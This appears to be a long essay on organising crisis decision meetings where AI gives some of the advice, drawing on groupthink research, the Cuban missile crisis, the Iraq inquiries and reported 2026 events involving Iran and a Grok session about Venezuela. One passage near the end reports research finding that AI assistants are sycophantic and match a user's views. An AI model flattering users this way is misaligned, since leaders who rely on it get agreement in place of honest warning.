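In *Groupthink*, the management scholar Aldag (2022) argues that Janis's theory became far more popular than the evidence for it warrants. Aldag describes an experiment, published in 2000, in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on people playing roles in a decision. Two predictions held up, seven results were statistically significant in the opposite direction, and fourteen were not significant. Other research linked cohesion, which Janis considered essential to groupthink, to less self-censorship and more dissent.

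Another objection is that people use the word "groupthink" too loosely. If it means whatever went wrong before a bad decision, every failure confirms the theory. Janis himself reserved the label for cases with nearly all the symptoms, the conditions that cause them and the resulting faults in decision-making. His historical cases are also disputed. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that newer evidence showed Kennedy had sought more outside advice before the Bay of Pigs than Janis thought.

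Janis's theory of groupthink remains unproved, and Aldag has criticized it for decades. Role-playing experiments may miss the pressure of a real crisis, where Janis expected groupthink to occur, but that limitation isn't evidence for the theory. Pressure to conform is much better established. Solomon Asch's earlier experiments showed people going along with a group's plainly wrong answer. Research also gives more support to two of Janis's secondary causes, isolation from outsiders and members with similar backgrounds, than to cohesion.

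Aldag thinks the remedies can still help in high-stress decisions where the quality of the choice matters most. They may work best in newly formed groups, since longtime colleagues may already feel secure enough to disagree. It therefore makes more sense for a convener to keep a friendly, experienced team together, add someone with a different background, leave a route open for outside objections, and ask the leader to speak late.

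### Multiple advocacy

Janis wanted members of a group to think more critically. The political scientist Alexander George asked how a president could make use of the rivalry between departments. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he set three requirements. The president must make sure the advocates cover the range of worthwhile options, reduce or compensate for inequalities in the resources they need to argue well, and have someone find and correct faults in the process before those faults affect the choice. George identified nine kinds of fault in past American decisions to intervene or escalate.

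The second requirement, that advocates be evenly matched, is easy to neglect. The notes to George's article list an advocate's resources, including access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. Bargaining skill and personal standing matter too, so a junior official who merely represents a department is a poor match for a four-star general. AI can widen the gap if, as Chivvis and Kavanagh expect, the richest agencies have the best systems. The convener could then give the diplomats extra analysts, more time or use of the defense ministry's system.

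George wanted the national security adviser to manage the process as a "custodian". He thought the custodian should not also be a policy adviser, public spokesman, protector of the president's political power or implementer of decisions, because these roles conflict. His example was the 1965 American intervention in the Dominican Republic. If Bundy, then the national security adviser, favored intervening, as one critical account reported, that must have made it harder for him to protect the president's other options.

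*The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a 1988 thesis by Moens, loosened George's rule. It tested the model on four foreign policy issues from President Jimmy Carter's first two years, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. When advisers agreed, the procedure did not produce a range of options, and a custodian who joined the debate could improve it. Moens concluded that presidents must look for a reasonable spread of opinion when they appoint advisers. It is too late to arrange that on the night of a crisis. Destler (1972), replying to George, doubted that a custodian would have enough influence.

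Vigorous debate cannot make up for missing knowledge either, so a convener who brings in opposing voices still needs someone who knows the facts. George pointed to President Eisenhower's 1954 decision not to intervene in Indochina. Eisenhower's advisers argued unusually well, but none of them had an adequate analysis of the situation. George also warned that crises strain multiple advocacy just when it is most needed.

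### The nine jobs a crisis meeting needs

These cases suggest nine functions for a meeting in which AI has supplied some of the advice.

Somebody must *decide*, and everyone should know who that is. Somebody must also *assess the intelligence*, including what is missing. *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* records that Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked whether the government had found everything in Cuba, and that McCone answered "not all—maybe 30%".

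The person *commanding the operation* has to explain what the forces can do and what they are already doing. On October 26 McCone reported that he had halted a CIA plan to land ten teams in Cuba by submarine, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). If the teams had landed during the negotiations, Moscow might well have thought an invasion was starting.

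*Legal advice* can change a plan as well as approve it. In 1962, lawyers from the Justice and State Departments disagreed over whether a blockade needed approval from the Organization of American States. It therefore became important to know whether the United States could get that approval, which was a question for *diplomacy*. Edwin Martin, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, predicted that it could, and Robert Kennedy pressed him on this because a failed attempt would have been disastrous.

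*Domestic consequences* include public and legislative reaction and the effects on prices, ports and citizens abroad. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) record that on October 23 the committee discussed how to brief Congress and the press and handed out assignments. The *challenge* function goes to someone who looks for the weakest point in the favored plan and has permission to keep asking about it.

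*Explaining the AI's output* is close to a job Arthur Lundahl did for the committee. Few ministers could read a photograph taken from high altitude, so Lundahl, who ran the government's photographic interpretation center, briefed the advisers on what the pictures showed and how much of Cuba they covered. Someone now has to do the same for an AI-assisted estimate.

*Recording* preserves who recommended what. The evening entry in the Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) is a good model. It notes that McNamara recommended calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, involving 14,000 people, and that the president approved.

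### Which jobs one person can combine

One person can take on two of the nine functions if doing one well gives them no reason to do the other badly. A prime minister who has fought several elections can judge the domestic consequences as well as make the decision. A foreign ministry lawyer can often advise on both the law and the likely reaction of the state concerned.

The commander should not also be the only judge of the intelligence that justifies the operation. The CIA held both jobs in the Bay of Pigs planning, and its representatives answered every doubt about their own assumptions.

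The decider should not be the only person who challenges the advice. Kennedy's skeptical questions in 1961 did not prevent the Bay of Pigs failure, because the CIA treated each one as a query to answer and nobody else pursued it. George doubted that a political leader could adequately play the generalist, his term for a participant who asks the naive questions that experts overlook. Experts often have a tacit agreement not to question one another's specialties, so the role suits someone outside that agreement.

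The *AI operator*, who writes the questions to the advisory AI and passes on its answers, should not be the challenger. An operator who criticizes an answer may have to admit asking a bad question. The operator also controls what everyone else sees of the exchange, which puts even an honest operator in the position of a mindguard. If the operator asks the same system for objections, those objections may have the same gaps in data as the original estimate. The operator can explain the output as long as someone else can read the questions and answers in full.

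An official who sincerely doubts the plan is a better challenger than one assigned the role by rota. But even a sincere doubter can become someone whose objection everyone expects and nobody has to answer. President Lyndon Johnson greeted Bill Moyers, an aide with doubts about the Vietnam War, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Janis calls such people domesticated. Experiments have begun to test whether an AI could supply the dissent, but a person should still be responsible for getting an answer to it.

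The recorder should have no side in the argument. Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, took part in the debate of October 19, 1962, and drafted its minutes. In them, Acheson rejects a legal requirement "apparently suggested by Mr. Meeker". Nothing indicates that Meeker distorted anything, but readers have to rely on his own account of what he argued.

### An invented example: stopping a foreign ship

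Suppose an intelligence assessment, partly drafted by a chatbot, concludes that a cargo ship is carrying missile parts to a hostile country. The ship flies a neutral state's flag and will reach port in thirty hours. The navy proposes to stop and search it. The prime minister's office could fill in this table before calling anyone.

| Function | Office holder | Deputy | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
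| Deciding | Prime minister | Deputy prime minister, if the law allows | Is the cargo dangerous enough to risk a clash at sea? |
| Assessing intelligence | Head of intelligence assessment | Senior analyst for the region | What evidence would remain without the chatbot's draft? |
| Commanding the operation | Chief of the defense staff | Vice chief | Until what moment can the boarding party turn back? |
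| Legal advice | Attorney general | Foreign ministry's legal adviser | What right do we have to board without the flag state's consent? |
| Diplomacy | Foreign minister | Ambassador to the flag state, by secure line | Would the flag state agree to a search if we asked now? |
| Domestic consequences | Finance minister | Interior minister | Who at home suffers if the hostile country retaliates? |
| Challenge | Senior official from a department with no part in the plan | Retired commander with current clearance | What innocent explanation fits the same facts? |
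| Explaining the AI's output | Specialist who knows the system | Specialist from another agency | What did staff ask it, and which sentences did it write? |
| Recording | Cabinet secretary | Private secretary | What had the prime minister heard before choosing? |

The answers affect one another. If the specialist reports that the system inferred the cargo from a vague entry in a shipping document, the head of assessment has to say what else supports the claim, and the challenger can ask whether the same entry would fit farm machinery. The ambassador may then report that the flag state would order the ship into a friendly port for inspection. That would give the prime minister an option missing from the navy's proposal, without anyone having to reject the navy's advice.

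Whether to intercept a ship can depend on its cargo, flag or charter, and one expert may not know about all three. In 1962, the committee let the tanker *Bucharest* through the quarantine because it carried only oil, which was not on the list of forbidden goods. The advisers also heard that the Soviet Union could move arms on ships from outside its bloc by chartering them without a crew.

Deputies matter because a crisis may start while the foreign minister is on a plane. A deputy who has never seen the plan or the AI system can't do the job. At the committee's October 23 meeting, Bundy proposed giving each member a working staffer. A convener today could do the same and brief those people before a crisis.

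### When one more person is worth it

The prime minister in the example could reasonably want to add an energy adviser, a second admiral and the minister for ports, since each might know something useful. But each added speaker makes the meeting longer. If twelve people speak for five minutes each, the meeting lasts an hour, and with eighteen it lasts an hour and a half. A decision due in minutes needs a much smaller group.

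Fear of leaks is a weaker reason to keep the group small than it seems. Before the Bay of Pigs, Bowles, Murrow and Hilsman already knew of the plan, and news of it was getting out. Keeping their objections from the group protected no secret and deprived Kennedy of three warnings. In 1962, at least fourteen advisers knew about the missiles on the first day. Some newspapers pieced together much of the story, but Kennedy was still able to announce the missiles himself six days later. This one case does not show that large groups are safe, and even a small leak would ruin a proposal to board a ship tonight. The convener should ask what an extra person would learn that they do not already know, and how much damage a leak of that information would do before the operation ends.

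Silence is harder to notice than a leak because a well-attended meeting looks like thorough consultation. An additional expert who says nothing adds no information and may strengthen the impression that everyone agrees. Schlesinger was at the table and had an objection, but it went unheard at the vote.

A newcomer should therefore attend if they can answer a question that nobody else present can, and if the answer might change the decision. Many such people need to attend only part of the meeting. The energy adviser can join by secure line when the group starts discussing retaliation, listen, speak and leave. This is more reliable than a memo, which someone must choose to read aloud. The chair should address the question to the adviser by name, then ask whether anyone shares the adviser's doubt before inviting the navy to rebut it.

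## Decide whether to leave someone out, and who answers for it

A convener who keeps a meeting small will eventually *exclude* someone, meaning leave out a person whose office, expertise or responsibility entitles them to take part. Leaving out the serving head of the navy is exclusion if the plan depends on ships, but leaving out a retired admiral with opinions about a blockade is not. Exclusion is sometimes right, but it leaves fewer people who saw the decision being made and can explain it afterward.

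### What it takes to hold someone to account

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, which can be as informal as bad publicity. Politicians often say "accountable" when they mean conscientious, but an inquiry can use Bovens's narrower meaning. By his definition, a president who explains decisions in daily interviews but never faces a committee is not accountable.

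When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Blaming only the person at the top ignores what others did, and blaming everyone equally obscures who was most at fault. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, asking whether each contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. An official whom nobody told of a danger has a stronger excuse than an adviser who knew of it and kept quiet.

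Automation can push blame toward the wrong person. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where an indicator light led operators to think a stuck-open valve had closed. Investigators named the operators' mistakes as a major cause. In a crisis meeting, the person most exposed is the junior official who typed the question into a chatbot. If the answer proves wrong, that official's name is on the exchange, while the roles of the minister who demanded it in ten minutes and the manager who bought the system are harder to trace.

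### The small circle before the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In June, CNN reporters Sean Lyngaas and Zachary Cohen reported that before the war President Trump had cut the National Security Council staff from roughly 200 to less than half that, as three sources estimated. AlterNet's *Trump took 'sledgehammer' to security council before Iran war*, which quotes their report at length, says that Trump debated strategy with a few allies, such as envoy Steve Witkoff and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Military planners were "kept at arm's length" and then abruptly told to move forces to the Middle East. Ynetnews wrote that the planners were "excluded", which is stronger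 than CNN's wording.

Some outlets put the original number of staff nearer 350, according to International Business Times UK's *Conspiracy Theorist Laura Loomer Helped Thin Trump's Security Council*. The starting date may explain much of the gap. On January 22, 2025, the administration's third day, the White House told 160 officials on loan from other departments to clear their desks, according to an insider's account in Lawfare, a national security publication. Subtracting them from 350 leaves about 190, close to CNN's figure.

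The administration and its critics also disagree about why Trump made the cuts. Rubio called them "right-sizing" in line with the council's original purpose. CNN reported that Trump acted at least partly at the urging of Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who claimed that the staff were disloyal. A convener can defend a smaller staff by showing that it works faster, but removing people for suspected disloyalty is much harder to defend because it tends to exclude those most likely to disagree.

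The circle was small but included experts. The Irish Times' *US attack on Iran shows Donald Trump's preference for instinct over strategy* (2026) names Rubio, Vice President JD Vance, CIA director John Ratcliffe, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region. In February, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also briefed the president in the Situation Room, with the director of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, on a screen behind him, according to The New York Times' *How Trump Took the U.S. to War With Iran*. If CNN's sources are right, Netanyahu had better access to the president at that stage than the American planners who would have to move the ships.

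Trump did hear warnings. According to an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarized in The New Republic's *Trump Ignored Every Warning He Got on Iran War*, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told him in February that killing Khamenei would bring harder-line leaders to power and tighten Iran's grip on the strait. Caine warned that an all-out campaign would overstretch the forces and run down weapons stocks. The report conflicts with Treverton's (2026) *How the National Security Council typically functions*, which concluded that neither Gabbard nor anyone else from the intelligence agencies had been part of the decision. Treverton based this on Gabbard's March testimony to senators that it was not the agencies' job to determine what counted as an imminent threat. He knows the usual process from chairing the National Intelligence Council under President Obama, but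 he was interpreting her testimony from outside. Ratcliffe's reported presence also counts against his conclusion. Still, Gabbard may have warned the president and been absent when he made the decision.

The White House rejects this account entirely. Spokeswoman Anna Kelly told CNN the council was more effective than ever and called it "beyond laughable" to suggest that the relevant departments had no part in planning the war, Ynetnews reported. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said Trump had been fully briefed on the risks and judged them worth taking, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. She has also said he asks everyone in the room for an honest opinion, whatever their title, ArcaMax reported.

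Some former officials who spoke to CNN defended a smaller council. Two acknowledged that it lets leaders bypass the bureaucracy and act faster in a crisis, and one credited the lack of bureaucracy for how quickly Trump produced a plan to end the war in Gaza. Another warned that a large staff can start to believe it has authority over decisions that belong to the president. Alexander Gray, the council's chief of staff in Trump's first term, made a similar case on the record after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025. He told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the council exists to coordinate and doesn't need a huge staff for that.

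The evidence of harm is strongest for coordination. Officials told CNN that a broader council could have worked more closely with Gulf allies and examined the threat to the strait more thoroughly. One source said that the forces already in the region were not suited to keeping the strait open, and that the carrier groups could do nothing to change that once the bombing started. Planners would therefore have been most useful before the attack, when someone could still have sent different ships. It is doubtful that including more people would have changed the decision to attack. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the failure lay in the president's decision-making, since the analysis was available and he overrode it. On that view, Trump would have ignored warnings from a larger meeting too. Both accounts can be right, because a leader who is set on a war may still need help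 preparing for it.

Leaving people out of a decision also makes it harder for them to carry it out. After the June 2025 strikes, Middle Eastern officials pressed US embassies for explanations, but nobody had alerted the diplomats there, who could only refer the officials to Trump's public remarks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Iran International. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, says more generally that working-level officials test the options and coordinate what follows, including with allies.

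Explanations of the 2026 war differed even among those who were present. Rubio told reporters that the United States joined because Israel was about to strike anyway. Trump said the next day that he believed Iran would attack first and that he might have forced Israel's hand. Democratic senator Ron Wyden tried to learn what economic advice the president had received. According to Wyden, the assistant Treasury secretary for economic policy told Senate staff that he knew of no Treasury officials who had analyzed energy markets before the attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the department relies on hundreds of career economists but did not say whether any had advised on the war. Wyden opposes the administration, so his summary needs checking, but Bessent's answer did not settle the question. A committee can't hold anyone responsible for a missing analysis if no one was assigned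 to supply it.

### When aides keep the decider out

On April 3, 2026, Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter over southwestern Iran. US forces quickly recovered the pilot, but the second crew member, an Air Force colonel, hid in the mountains for nearly two days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Caine told Trump that the Pentagon had planned for such a case. Once the Pentagon had confirmed the colonel's identity, Hegseth went to the Oval Office for a final order, which Trump gave at once, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Commandos rescued the colonel early on April 5.

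A later Journal article, also in To Vima, reported that aides had kept the president out of the room where they were getting minute-by-minute reports. An unnamed senior administration official said the aides thought his impatience would not help, so they updated him at "meaningful moments". Vance joined the meeting from Camp David and chief of staff Susie Wiles from Florida. Trump, who had screamed at aides for hours on the Friday, received updates by phone.

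The administration's public account is very different. The White House's *While President Trump Directed Heroic Rescue, the Radical Left Spread Deranged Lies* (2026) places Trump in the Oval Office and the Situation Room, commanding the mission. It was a reply to rumors about his health and does not address the Journal's claim. Leavitt had said that he was in the Oval Office on both days, getting constant updates from Hegseth, who visited repeatedly. When Representative Dan Goldman, a Democrat, wrote that aides had excluded the commander-in-chief from commanding an operation, White House communications director Steven Cheung replied that Goldman had been "duped by fake news", according to The Daily Beast's *Triggered Trump Goon Loses It Over 25th Amendment Call*. Cheung did not specify which part was false. Goldman also claimed more than the Journal, which reported that Trump ordered the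 rescue and then missed the running commentary.

That distinction matters for judging the aides. A leader who has approved a rescue doesn't need to follow every helicopter, and an anxious leader may tempt commanders to explain themselves when they should be running the operation. But the plan changed repeatedly. Gunfire forced back the first attempt to reach the colonel, and two large transport planes got stuck in the ground inside Iran. If a setback had required a new political choice, such as risking many more troops, only the president could have made it. By picking the "meaningful moments," the aides were also deciding when he would have a chance to intervene.

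John Poindexter, President Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, testified to Congress in 1987 that he had deliberately not told Reagan that staff were diverting money from arms sales to Iran to rebels in Nicaragua. He wanted Reagan to be able to deny knowing about it. Nothing suggests that Trump's aides had that motive, but in both cases unelected staff decided what the elected leader would hear. Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can formally remove a president's powers by declaring the president unable to do the job. The president can contest that declaration before Congress, a safeguard that doesn't exist when staff exclude a president informally.

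Aides who think a leader's presence would do harm should tell the leader and agree on terms in advance. The leader can then delegate running the operation to a named person and list the events that must be referred back to the leader, such as a large increase in the force. The Journal did not report whether Trump had agreed to anything like this. If he had, the episode was ordinary delegation; if he hadn't, the aides made a decision about his authority that no named official has yet defended.

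### What two inquiries found about Britain and Iraq

The British government joined the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 largely on the ground that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to acquire nuclear ones. Troops found no stockpiles of these weapons. Two official inquiries examined how Prime Minister Tony Blair and his colleagues made the decision. The inquiries could read secret papers and question the participants, so their evidence is much better than anything yet available on Iran.

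Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, led the earlier one. His *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found that the Cabinet had discussed Iraq 24 times in the year before the war, so Blair had not excluded his ministers from the subject. But some 25 meetings of a small group of ministers, officials and military officers provided the framework for decisions, and officials wrote excellent papers that never went to the Cabinet. Butler thought that ministers outside the small group could therefore contribute much less of their own judgment. He also criticized a change that made senior Cabinet Office officials into Blair's own advisers, which weakened their support for the Cabinet as a whole. Rubio's double role creates the conflict that George warned about, in which one person both manages the debate and takes a side in it.

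Butler's clearest example of a harmful exclusion comes from September 2002, when the government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. Experts at the defense ministry's Defence Intelligence Staff doubted some of its firmer claims. A new secret report appeared to support those claims, but the Secret Intelligence Service, known as MI6, restricted it to protect the source, so the experts best able to assess it did not see it. Butler accepted that the source needed protection but concluded that it was wrong to keep such an important report from the people who could have judged its credibility. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. The experts had been in much the same position as a minister who is told that "the system" has confirmed an estimate but cannot see how.

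John Chilcot, a retired senior official, chaired the longer inquiry. *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) found that Blair had made most of the decisions before the war in meetings with one or two ministers and a few officials, and that some of these meetings had no minutes. In July 2002 he sent President George W. Bush a note promising to be with him "whatever", without discussing or agreeing it with his colleagues. The inquiry concluded that the note made it much harder for Britain to withdraw its support later. It also identified several points in 2002 and 2003 when a group of ministers should have discussed policy using advice from all the departments.

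People can attend a meeting where a decision is made and still not see important advice. At the British Cabinet's last meeting before the invasion of Iraq, on March 17, 2003, ministers had the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, in the room and a short written statement that the war would be lawful. They did not have his much longer advice of March 7, which had called a further United Nations resolution the safest legal course. They bore collective responsibility for the decision, though nobody had shown them its weakest point. Chilcot's inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, but it found that the Cabinet should have known about the legal uncertainty.

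A better-informed Cabinet might still have chosen war, as the House of Commons did the next day by 412 votes to 149. The inquiries also differed in how they dealt with responsibility shared by many people. Butler told reporters that no single individual was to blame for the intelligence failures and that the operation had been collective. Chilcot named the decisions that Blair, Goldsmith and others should have handled differently. But his report came out thirteen years after the invasion and nine years after Blair had left office, and the inquiry could not punish anyone. Of the three parts of Bovens's definition, the inquiry achieved explanation and judgment but brought hardly any consequences beyond damage to reputations.

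### Whether an AI can stand in for the person left out

A leader can now ask an AI how a country will react, as Trump reportedly asked Grok about Venezuela, instead of calling in an ambassador who always objects. The accounts of the Iran deliberations do not describe a chatbot replacing the planners in this way. The main argument against this substitution is that an adviser whom the leader left out can still answer questions, resign and testify, while an AI can do none of these.

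There are examples of all three from the Iraq war. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, thought the invasion was unlawful and resigned days before it, after nearly thirty years in the service. She explained her reasons publicly to the Chilcot inquiry in 2010. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the Cabinet and told the Commons why. Brian Jones, who had led the weapons experts at the Defence Intelligence Staff, described the experts' doubts to a separate judicial inquiry in 2003.

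An AI is hard to question about its past advice. An investigator can put the leader's question to the chatbot again, but the answer may differ, and the company may have replaced the model in the meantime. If the investigator asks why the system gave its earlier advice, it will produce a plausible explanation, but it has no memory of why it gave the advice. A saved transcript is more useful because it would show exactly what the leader read, which is more than investigators in South Korea had when they tried to reconstruct what ministers said about martial law. But a transcript contains only answers to the questions someone asked, while a human adviser can also tell a committee that nobody asked about the strait.

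An AI can't resign. It may refuse a request, but the leader can reword it or open a competitor's product, and the public is unlikely to hear of the refusal. A resignation attracts attention because the person gives something up. Wilmshurst gave up her career, which made her objection hard to dismiss as routine caution.

Testimony is the part that others could supply to some extent. Employees of the company that built the system can tell a committee how they trained and tested it, and a government can cancel the contract. This brings back the problem of many hands, since hundreds of people contributed to the model, but none of them chose the sentence the leader read and often they could not explain it.

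The argument has weaknesses, because human advisers often fail to use the powers that distinguish them from machines. Vance counseled against war with Iran, then argued for a fast and decisive attack once it became apparent that Trump favored military action, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Cancryn's CNN report, *Vance, Rubio and others in Trump's inner circle preached caution on Iran*. He did not resign. Cook was the only member of Blair's Cabinet to leave before the invasion of Iraq. US presidents also resist letting White House advisers testify. The Bush administration at first refused to let national security adviser Condoleezza Rice testify publicly under oath to the September 11 commission, and gave way in 2004 under political pressure. Most of CNN's sources on the Iran war would speak only anonymously, so no committee can recall them.

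An adviser's power to testify can influence a leader even if the adviser never uses it. A president who overrules an ambassador has to consider that the ambassador may one day describe the conversation. Overruling a chatbot carries no such risk unless someone saves the exchange and gives it to an investigator.

A more serious objection is that officials may be too afraid to give warnings. One former official told CNN that people at the reduced council were afraid to bring the president bad news. A chatbot can't be fired, so it might give a warning that a frightened official would withhold. However, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants tended to adjust their answers to match a user's views. The paper linked this partly to training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.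 A leader who reveals a preference may therefore get agreement from both the chatbot and the staff.

Replacing the ambassador with an AI weakens accountability because it removes a witness, someone who knows what the leader heard and can be made to say so. This is true even if the AI's advice is better than the ambassador's, as it may be in a particular case. A convener can keep the witness by using the AI alongside the ambassador and letting the ambassador comment on its answer.

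### The case for a smaller circle

Leaders have a legitimate claim to wide freedom in choosing their confidants. Under the US Constitution, the president "may require" written opinions from the heads of departments but doesn't have to. Voters elect a president partly for that person's judgment, and an official who could insist on attending every meeting would gain influence that nobody voted for. This freedom doesn't justify hiding the choice, because voters can't judge a leader's selection of advisers if they never learn whom the leader ignored.

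Confidentiality can justify leaving out a person who has no need to know an operation's time or place. The Irish Times reported that not much leaked from Trump's small sessions on Iran, whereas under Obama news of Situation Room discussions sometimes appeared online before the meetings ended. Advisers may also speak more frankly if they don't expect their words to leak. But keeping the group small doesn't guarantee secrecy. In March 2025, Trump's officials discussed strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat that included a journalist by mistake. Before the Iraq war, restricting a report protected its source but also hid that the source was unreliable. Usually the convener can withhold the name of a source or the hour of an attack and still ask an expert whether a claim is plausible.

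Speed is a good reason to leave someone out when a decision is due in minutes, but it was a poor one before the Iran war. Trump heard Netanyahu's briefing in February and attacked on the last day of the month, so planners could have had at least some days to comment. Formal process also tends to weaken as a war goes on. The historian John Gans calls the council's work before the 1991 Gulf War the "gold standard", but he told CNN that President George H. W. Bush eventually stopped convening formal meetings. A leader under pressure will probably narrow the group, so the convener should plan for the people who are left out.

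Attendance can also spread blame, since a leader can later point to everyone who attended. Leaving people out concentrates the blame on fewer people.

The journalist John Dickerson argued on his website in 2026 that the president was one part of a wider failure in earlier American disasters, but that in Iran Trump rejected the process and "the failure is his alone".

Thompson's problem of many hands would then disappear, and a leader who decides alone is easier to blame. But Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum that can find out what happened and impose consequences. The fewer people who were present, the fewer the forum can question. Trump is in his second term and can't stand for reelection, so responsibility that rests on him alone may have little effect unless Congress acts.

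### How to leave someone out

No procedure can excuse leaving out someone the leader is legally required to consult, such as the South Korean ministers. For everyone else with a claim to attend, the convener can follow four steps, which take only a few minutes if staff have prepared a form.

The convener writes one sentence giving the reason for leaving someone out, before the meeting or, if there is no time, as soon as possible afterward. Acceptable reasons include a conflict of interest, the lack of a secure line, and a deadline that will pass before anyone can reach the person. If the convener expects a minister to object, that is a reason to invite the minister. "The AI has already covered this" is not an acceptable reason, because the AI can't replace a person who would answer for the advice.

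**The form should name who made the choice.** The name beside the sentence should be a person's, not "the prime minister's office." If the decider chose, the form should say so, to protect the aide who made the phone calls from taking the blame. If an aide chose, the decider should know before the meeting starts. If Trump's aides had followed this step in April 2026, an inquiry could ask a particular official why the president was not on the line.

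**Other ways to supply the missing view.** The convener asks a deputy, or someone else who knows the subject and is independent of the plan's supporters, to raise the absent person's concerns. A written note is a weaker substitute. An AI may help draft questions the absent person would probably ask, for a participant to raise at the meeting. If secrecy is the obstacle, the convener can remove the sensitive details and consult the expert on the rest.

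**The convener tells the person afterward**, at a time the convener sets, such as the end of the operation or the next morning, what the leader decided, what advice the leader heard and whether an AI produced any of it. The person may then add a written comment. This gives the convener a reason to be honest in the first step, because the person most likely to dispute the stated reason will read it.

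In the invented case of the cargo ship, suppose the finance minister's brother is thought to own part of the shipping line. The cabinet secretary advises the prime minister to leave the finance minister out, and the prime minister agrees. The form records the conflict of interest and both their names. The finance ministry's senior official attends instead and warns that the hostile country could stop buying the government's bonds. After the search, the cabinet secretary shows the finance minister the form, and the minister points out that the brother sold his shares a year ago. The minister was left out because of outdated information, but the meeting still heard about the financial risk, and the minister knows whom to ask about the error.

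## Decide who questions the AI and who hears its answers

Once the convener has decided who attends, someone still has to question the advisory AI, and that person can steer the discussion without giving an opinion. The best-known case so far is a December 2025 meeting in the Oval Office, which the public knows about mainly through one anonymous official.

### The Grok session

*What Trump Has Built*, Cortellessa's profile of President Trump in TIME (October 1, 2026), describes Elon Musk's return to the Oval Office for what the magazine called a clandestine meeting. An official who was present told TIME that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and about how Venezuelans would take Maduro's capture. According to the official, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive dictator with very little public support and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate if he fell.

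US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026. Celebrations followed, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious", according to the TIME passage that Goddard reproduced.

No evidence has emerged that the answer determined the raid, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* TIME did not report that Grok recommended capturing Maduro, as El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) points out, and planning had begun long before the conversation. In June 2025, according to El Español, Trump watched a special forces exercise that amounted to practice for storming Maduro's bunker. On October 15 he confirmed publicly that he had authorized covert CIA operations in Venezuela but would not say whether they were meant to overthrow Maduro, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. By December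 he may have asked Grok out of curiosity or for reassurance about a choice he had already made. If he was still undecided, the answer could have mattered a great deal.

The TIME passage doesn't settle which of these it was. It omits the exact wording of the question, whether Trump typed it himself, whether Grok's answer was longer than the official's summary, and whether anyone told the people planning the raid about it. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, noted that TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or his company, xAI. The Korea Times reported that when two House Democrats demanded in late October that Trump preserve his chatbot exchanges, a White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all records the law requires. That reply neither confirms nor denies the session. Democrats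 gain the power to subpoena witnesses on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), so some of the gaps may close.

### Who words the question

Trump's question, as the official reported it, was narrow but not leading. It presupposed that the capture would succeed and concerned only the public mood. A planner would also want to know who would take power, whether Maduro's armed supporters would fight, and how many people would die. The Venezuelan government says the attack killed about 100 people, according to Lidovky.cz's *Trump konzultoval únos Madura s Muskovým chatbotem Grok. Je důvtipný, chválil ho*. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, replaced him. Grok's answer could be entirely correct and still not help with any of those other questions.

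The prediction is also a poor test of Grok's skill. Accounts of the celebrations differ. Euronews reported large crowds across Venezuela, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026), while El Español refers more cautiously to sections of the population. A letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), who are hostile to Trump, mentions only exiles in the United States. Even if the crowds were large, the prediction was easy. Suppose a reliable system would get such a question right nine times in ten, and a system that tells users what they hope to hear would get it right seven times in ten. If someone first thought the two equally likely, one correct answer should raise their estimate that they have the reliable system to only 56 percent. That is weak evidence that Grok is ingenious, and the next question may be much harder.

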